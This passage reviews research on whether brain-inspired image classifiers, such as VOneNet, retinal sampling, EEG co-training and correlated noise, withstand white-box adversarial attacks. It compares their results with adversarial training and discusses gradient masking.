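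Both the argument and the reply are correct, and together they show that an engineer can't infer people's accuracy under the worst changes from their performance so far. If people get 90 percent of pictures right against today's attackers, their accuracy under the worst changes might still be 88 percent or 50 percent. Today's best network keeps about 74 percent, so a perfect copy of human perception would be far better than that network if the true figure were 88 percent, but far worse if it were 50 percent, even though it had inherited everything that made people look robust.

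Real copies will also be imperfect, which weakens the reply. A program could match people on nearly all pictures and still go wrong close to every photograph. Even at a budget of 2 levels, a photograph has so many altered versions that if the program disagreed with people on one in a billion of them, the number of disagreements would have more than 105,000 digits. An attacker with gradients needs to find only one. The copy would inherit human robustness only if it were accurate on these altered versions, which ordinary testing rarely reaches. The networks engineers have built so far borrow particular features of the brain and are much further from a perfect copy.

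Copying human vision in a program would also help defenders. Engineers could run white-box attacks on the program to measure how vulnerable it is. They could also retrain it when they found a weakness, which nobody can do to the human visual system. But some repairs would force a choice between two of the targets, robust accuracy and agreement with human perception. If a small change to a picture of a dog makes most people see a cat, retraining the program to answer "dog" improves its robust accuracy but makes it agree less with what people see.

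A program that imitated human perception would also be the best guide network yet for attacking people. An attacker could compute a change to an image using the program, then show the result to human viewers. The change would lose much less of its effect than one computed on a network that processes images differently from people. Engineers could repair the program once the attack became known, but people would remain vulnerable.

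## Whether defenses modelled on the brain withstand informed attackers

Several groups have built networks that copy parts of human vision. An attacker can read every parameter of these networks, so they can be tested against informed, or white-box, attacks, which people have never faced. If human robustness comes from mechanisms that engineers already know how to copy, the networks should stay accurate under such attacks. So far the gains in robustness have been modest and mostly against very small changes, and adversarial training has generally done as well or better.

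### A simulated primary visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced VOneNet, a network whose front end imitates the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The idea came from the finding that, among 30 networks, those that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 also kept more accuracy under weak white-box attacks (r = 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks).

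The front end works in three steps.

1. A bank of 512 filters scans the picture. Each filter responds to stripes of one orientation and width. The researchers drew these properties at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys, and training never changes them.
2. Half of the filters imitate V1's simple cells, which pass on a positive response a and turn a negative one into zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall. They combine a with the response b of a second filter whose bands are shifted by a quarter of a cycle, giving √((a² + b²)/2).
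3. The front end adds noise. A real neuron responds differently each time it receives the same picture, and the variance of its responses is about equal to their mean. If z is the response after step 2, the network therefore passes on z + √z · n, where n is a fresh random number with variance 1.

The model's responses are scaled to match V1 neurons, which average 0.324 spikes per picture over 25 milliseconds. The noise then has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the average response. An ordinary network such as ResNet-50, minus its first few layers, classifies the noisy output and is trained on ImageNet in the usual way.

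Randomness can mask a gradient, so Dapello and colleagues computed the gradient through the entire network, front end included, and averaged it over ten random draws at every step of projected gradient descent. They also confirmed that more steps and larger changes did more damage. Averaged over six such attacks, VOneNet kept 51.1 percent accuracy, compared with 16.4 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 52.3 percent for an adversarially trained one. VOneNet thus seemed nearly as robust as the adversarially trained network, and it lost much less accuracy on unaltered pictures, scoring 71.7 percent compared with that network's 62.4 and the ordinary network's 75.6.

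But the attacks could make only tiny changes to the pictures. Those that capped the change to each colour value allowed either one level out of 255 or a quarter of a level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. The usual cap for ImageNet is 4 levels, and the adversarially trained network in the comparison had been trained with that cap. At one level, VOneNet got about 30 percent of pictures right and the ordinary network about 1 percent. At 4 levels, VOneNet fell to nearly chance. The front end let the network tolerate changes roughly four times as large as before, which is a real improvement, but from a very low starting point.

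Most of the robustness came from the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack dropped by 30.6 percentage points. The noise did more than confuse the attacker, since more than half of the gain remained when VOneNet was trained with noise but ran without it during both the attack and the classification. Training with noise had evidently made the later layers rely on more robust features.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) explains another part of the effect. The noise makes a single clean picture produce a cloud of possible responses, and a small adversarial change doesn't push the response outside that cloud. Adversarial training seems to work differently, by limiting how far an attack can spread the responses to a category. If the cloud protects VOneNet, the protection should fail once a change is large enough to push the response outside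 it, which fits the collapse at 4 levels.

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the same front end on a small network and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with larger perturbations than the earlier test, up to the standard cap of 8 levels. The network got 9.5 percent right, about the same as guessing among ten categories, while an adversarially trained network got 31.5 percent. The two were almost equally accurate on unaltered pictures. Su and Kempe attribute the earlier, more favourable comparison to the weak attacks used in 2020. They tested small pictures and a network with only three layers, so their results don't show exactly how the original VOneNet would do.

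They then replaced the simulated cortex with a wavelet scattering transform, which splits a picture into waves of different sizes and directions and uses no data from animals. With noise of equal strength added to every output, the new network was 24.8 percent accurate under the same attack, but only 46.1 percent accurate on unaltered pictures. With weaker noise, the figures were 20.7 and 56.3 percent. In this setting, a generic filter with generic noise did better under attack than the simulated cortex, so the measurements from monkeys were not needed for robustness.

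### Sampling a picture as a retina does

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues tested whether copying the eye's uneven resolution makes a network more robust. One of their networks resampled each picture densely around a fixation point and more and more sparsely further out. It did this for five points, the middle and four near the corners, and averaged the five sets of scores. Another network imitated the range of scales at which V1 neurons work. Around each point, it took four crops of increasing size, shrank the larger three to the size of the smallest, and processed all four in separate branches before combining the results.

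The attacker computed gradients through all of this resampling. For changes of up to about 5 of 255 levels, the two mechanisms raised accuracy under attack by 0 to 30 percentage points, depending on the attack and the pictures. For larger changes, they made no significant difference. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the retinal version was slightly more accurate than the best comparison network (62.9 percent against 61.3), while the version with several scales was less accurate (56.3).

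Vuyyuru and colleagues report that neither mechanism depends on gradient masking. The advantage hardly changed when they increased the attack from 5 steps to 20, and it was larger against projected gradient descent than against the single-step attack. One of the comparison networks also averaged its scores over five ordinary crops, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. The gain seems real, but only for small changes to the image.

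A recent model of the retina shows how easily masking can produce a much more impressive result. Neighbouring light-sensitive cells share electric current through links called gap junctions, which smooths out isolated errors in the image. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a grid of these cells in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* and used it to filter greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures before three standard networks classified them. When attacked with projected gradient descent, the networks classified between 44 and 68 percent of the pictures correctly. When the researchers also trained the networks on pictures with random black and white specks, the range rose to between 69 and 85 percent, close to the accuracy without any attack.

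In those tests, the attacker's gradient did not pass through the filter. Yue and colleagues later rewrote the filter as an equivalent network of 600 steps, one for every half millisecond of simulated time, to let the gradient through. Both of their attacks then succeeded, and the changes they computed resembled those for an undefended network. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

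They also suggest that real vision benefits from the same effect, because no nerve fibres lead back from the cortex to the retina. But an attacker could compute the gradient without such fibres from an accurate description of a real retina, as Yue and colleagues did with their simulated one. The missing fibres would protect people only until someone had that description, which is security through obscurity in the strict sense.

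### Training on human brain recordings

Engineers can also leave a network's design alone and train it to reproduce brain activity. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which capture the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, from ten people who had looked at 16,540 photographs. The researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 both to name the object in each photograph and to predict the signal at 17 electrodes over the back of the head. They trained 720 networks, one for each combination of 24 designs, ten people and three random starting points.

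They then ran white-box attacks and compared each network with a ResNet-50 trained only to name objects. The gains were small, as the paper's title states, but they appeared across designs and starting points. Networks that predicted the EEG more accurately, particularly about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared, tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 depending on the attack.

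That correlation suggests that the networks learned something useful from the brain, but the controls weaken this evidence. When the researchers shuffled the EEG so that it no longer matched the photographs, or replaced it with random numbers, the networks still became somewhat more robust. In the best network, the real EEG helped more than either control, so the signal's content may have contributed, but part of the benefit evidently came from having any second task of this kind. Network design may also explain some of the correlation, since designs that combined information from two late stages of ResNet-50 generally did well on both measures. Guo, Choksi and colleagues leave open whether a better training method would bring larger gains or the approach itself is limited.

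### Noise with a structure

VOneNet adds noise to each simulated neuron independently. In real brains the variation is correlated, so that groups of neurons tend to respond too strongly or too weakly together. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether such correlations help. They measured how attacks shifted the activity of one layer in a small network and computed the covariance matrix

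C = Cov(x′ − x)

where x is the layer's activity for a clean picture and x′ its activity for the attacked version. The matrix records which units the attacks tend to shift together, and by how much. The researchers then added random noise with this covariance to the layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. The noise is strongest in the directions that attacks use most, so the later layers learn to pay less attention to them.

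On small grey pictures of clothing, the network with structured noise was 33 percent accurate under AutoPGD, a self-adjusting form of projected gradient descent. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 41 of 255 brightness levels. Accuracy was 4 percent when the same total amount of noise was spread evenly and independently over the units, and zero without noise. The structure of the noise clearly mattered, although strong noise also made the network less accurate on clean pictures.

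The connection to brains is less clear. The defender needs both the clean and the attacked version of each picture to compute C, and Preble and colleagues acknowledge that a brain probably doesn't work that way. The method resembles adversarial training, which also uses attacked pictures. However, noise shaped by random specks in the pictures, without any attack, gave similar protection, and an animal could plausibly encounter such specks.

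The network's accuracy against the best attacker is also at most 33 percent, and it may be lower. Preble and colleagues used standard attacks from a software library. Attacks on a random network usually work better when they average the gradient over many random draws. For VOneNet, averaging over ten draws lowered accuracy from 36.4 to 30.3 percent at a cap of one level.

In three comparisons on equal terms, the brain-inspired network never came out ahead of adversarial training.

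| Test | Pictures | Size of change | Brain-inspired network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dapello and colleagues, VOneNet | ImageNet | Average of six attacks, at most 1 level where the change per value was capped | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| Su and Kempe, VOneNet's front end | CIFAR-10 | At most 8 levels | 9.5% | 31.5% |
| Preble and colleagues, correlated noise | Grey pictures of clothing | At most about 26 levels | 57% | 74% |

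### Whether likeness to the brain predicts robustness

Each of these experiments tested one feature borrowed from biological vision. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) examined whether networks that resemble biological vision more closely are generally more robust. They used Brain-Score, a library that rates networks on 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from monkey visual cortex, some compare its answers with people's, and others measure performance on engineering tasks, such as recognising objects at low contrast.

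Brain-Score lists 434 networks, of which 197 were available. Hoak and colleagues removed 72 that would not load or did not suit ImageNet, and seven more they could not attack, leaving 118. They ran AutoAttack on these with caps of a quarter, a half and one level. They kept the caps low because higher ones would have reduced most networks to zero accuracy and hidden the differences between them.

Average likeness to the brain predicted robustness poorly. Neural likeness explained at most 13 percent of the variance in robust accuracy, a correlation of about 0.36. Likeness to human behaviour explained 7.1 percent at the smallest budget, and the relationship was not statistically significant at the other two. Engineering performance explained the most variance, up to 27 percent, but the relationship was significant only at the two smaller budgets.

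Hoak and colleagues looked at individual benchmarks as well as averages. Some predicted robustness well, especially those that measured how V1 and its neighbour V2 respond to textures, or whether a network judges objects by shape instead of texture. Many behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets. Agreement with human judgments is a separate target from robustness, so the two need not improve together.

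The weak average is compatible with Dapello and colleagues' correlation of 0.85, which means that V1 likeness explained about 72 percent of the variance in robustness among their 30 networks. They used a single set of recordings of V1's responses to textures and noise, apparently the same recordings behind one of the benchmarks that Hoak and colleagues found most predictive. Robustness to very small changes therefore goes along with resembling V1's response to textures, but hardly with resembling the brain in general.

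Hoak and colleagues could not attack seven networks, all VOneNets, because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier reports may have overestimated VOneNet's robustness. The suggestion is reasonable, but AutoAttack's failure to run is weak evidence for it. Dapello and colleagues had passed gradients through VOneNet's front end without difficulty, and their attacks grew stronger with more steps, as expected if the gradients are informative.

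Su and Kempe got AutoAttack to run on a network with the VOneNet front end. It left accuracy at 27.6 percent, whereas projected gradient descent cut it to 9.5 percent. Under AutoAttack alone, the network would have ranked slightly above the adversarially trained one, which scored 26.2 percent. VOneNet was probably overrated, but mainly because the original attack budgets were so small. The results also show that testing with a standard set of attacks can badly overestimate the robustness of a network that adds noise.

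Dropping the VOneNets also limited the study, because these networks were built specifically to imitate a part of the brain. Most of the resemblance that Hoak and colleagues measured was therefore accidental, so their results are weaker evidence about what deliberate copying could achieve.

### Attacks on the neurons that engineers might copy

Defenses modelled on the brain assume that its neurons are worth copying. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, tested this by attacking 21 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of a monkey. Over six days, they repeatedly fitted an adversarially trained network to the sites, used it to compute changes to pictures, showed these to the monkey and refitted the network to the responses. They measured sensitivity as the change in each site's response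 divided by its normal variation between pictures, and did the same for single units in artificial networks. The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Even changes with a Euclidean length of 1, less than turning a single pixel from black to white, affected the neurons' responses, although people could hardly detect these changes. The neurons may be more sensitive than measured, because the attack on them relied on an imperfect model, whereas the artificial units faced white-box attacks. A perfect copy of these neurons would therefore give engineers individual units no more robust than those in adversarially trained networks.

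It would not follow that a monkey or a person is as easy to fool as an adversarially trained network, because an attacker has to change a decision that depends on a great many neurons. Suppose a decision depends on the average response of 100 neurons. Shifting one of them by three standard deviations moves the average by only 0.03 standard deviations, while shifting all of them by 0.1 in the same direction moves it by 0.1. The stability of a decision therefore depends on whether the neurons' errors add up, not only on how sensitive each neuron is. Guo, Lee and colleagues say that primate recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the population of neurons or some later area may correct the errors.

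### Why the gains have been modest

Perhaps the brain has little robustness to copy. The sensitive neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex are consistent with this, as are the large changes to pictures that made most of Gaziv and colleagues' viewers abandon the original category. If human vision were only about as robust as a good adversarially trained network, we shouldn't expect a partial copy of it to do better.

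The alternative is that the copies leave out what matters. VOneNet imitates one early stage of vision and hands the result to an ordinary network trained on labelled photographs. If L₁ is the most that the front end can magnify a change and L₂ the most that the rest can, then

change in the output ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖δ‖

Copying V1 affects only L₁ directly. If people are robust because the later stages of their visual system magnify changes less than a ResNet-50 does, VOneNet could reproduce V1 perfectly and still be fragile. Its copy of V1 is also far from perfect. Dapello and colleagues list several omissions, including how neurons adjust their responses to their neighbours' activity, and most of the processing in the retina and in the relay station between the eye and the cortex.

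Models that predict neurons equally well can differ greatly in robustness, so engineers may not learn which of these omissions to fix by predicting neurons better. VOneNet explained the V1 recordings about equally well with and without its noise, but removing the noise lowered its accuracy under attack by 30 points.

Both explanations predict modest gains, so the gains are weak evidence for either. The success of generic substitutes doesn't help distinguish them. When wavelets outperform a simulated cortex, or shuffled EEG helps a network, the gain did not depend on anything peculiar to the brain. That could be because the brain has nothing special to offer or because the copy failed to capture it. The experiments do count against the narrower claim that the known mechanisms of early vision are enough on their own to withstand an informed attacker at the usual budgets.

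Feedback and active viewing are the most obvious omissions. VOneNet processes a picture in one pass, and Vuyyuru and colleagues' network looks at the same five points in every picture. People, by contrast, move their eyes to whatever seems informative and can look again when something is odd. An attacker has fewer options when a change has to work across several different looks, which may be why even preset fixations helped a little. But feedback is unlikely to be the full explanation, since longer viewing did little to protect Gaziv and colleagues' participants.

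These features will also make networks harder to test. A rule that picks the next place to look jumps from one point to another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, like that of a rounding step. A feedback loop that runs for many cycles can make gradients vanish or explode. Such a network would probably do very well against standard attacks even if it weren't robust. An informed attacker would have to unroll the loop, as Yue and colleagues did with their simulated retina, and replace the rule for where to look with a smoother one.
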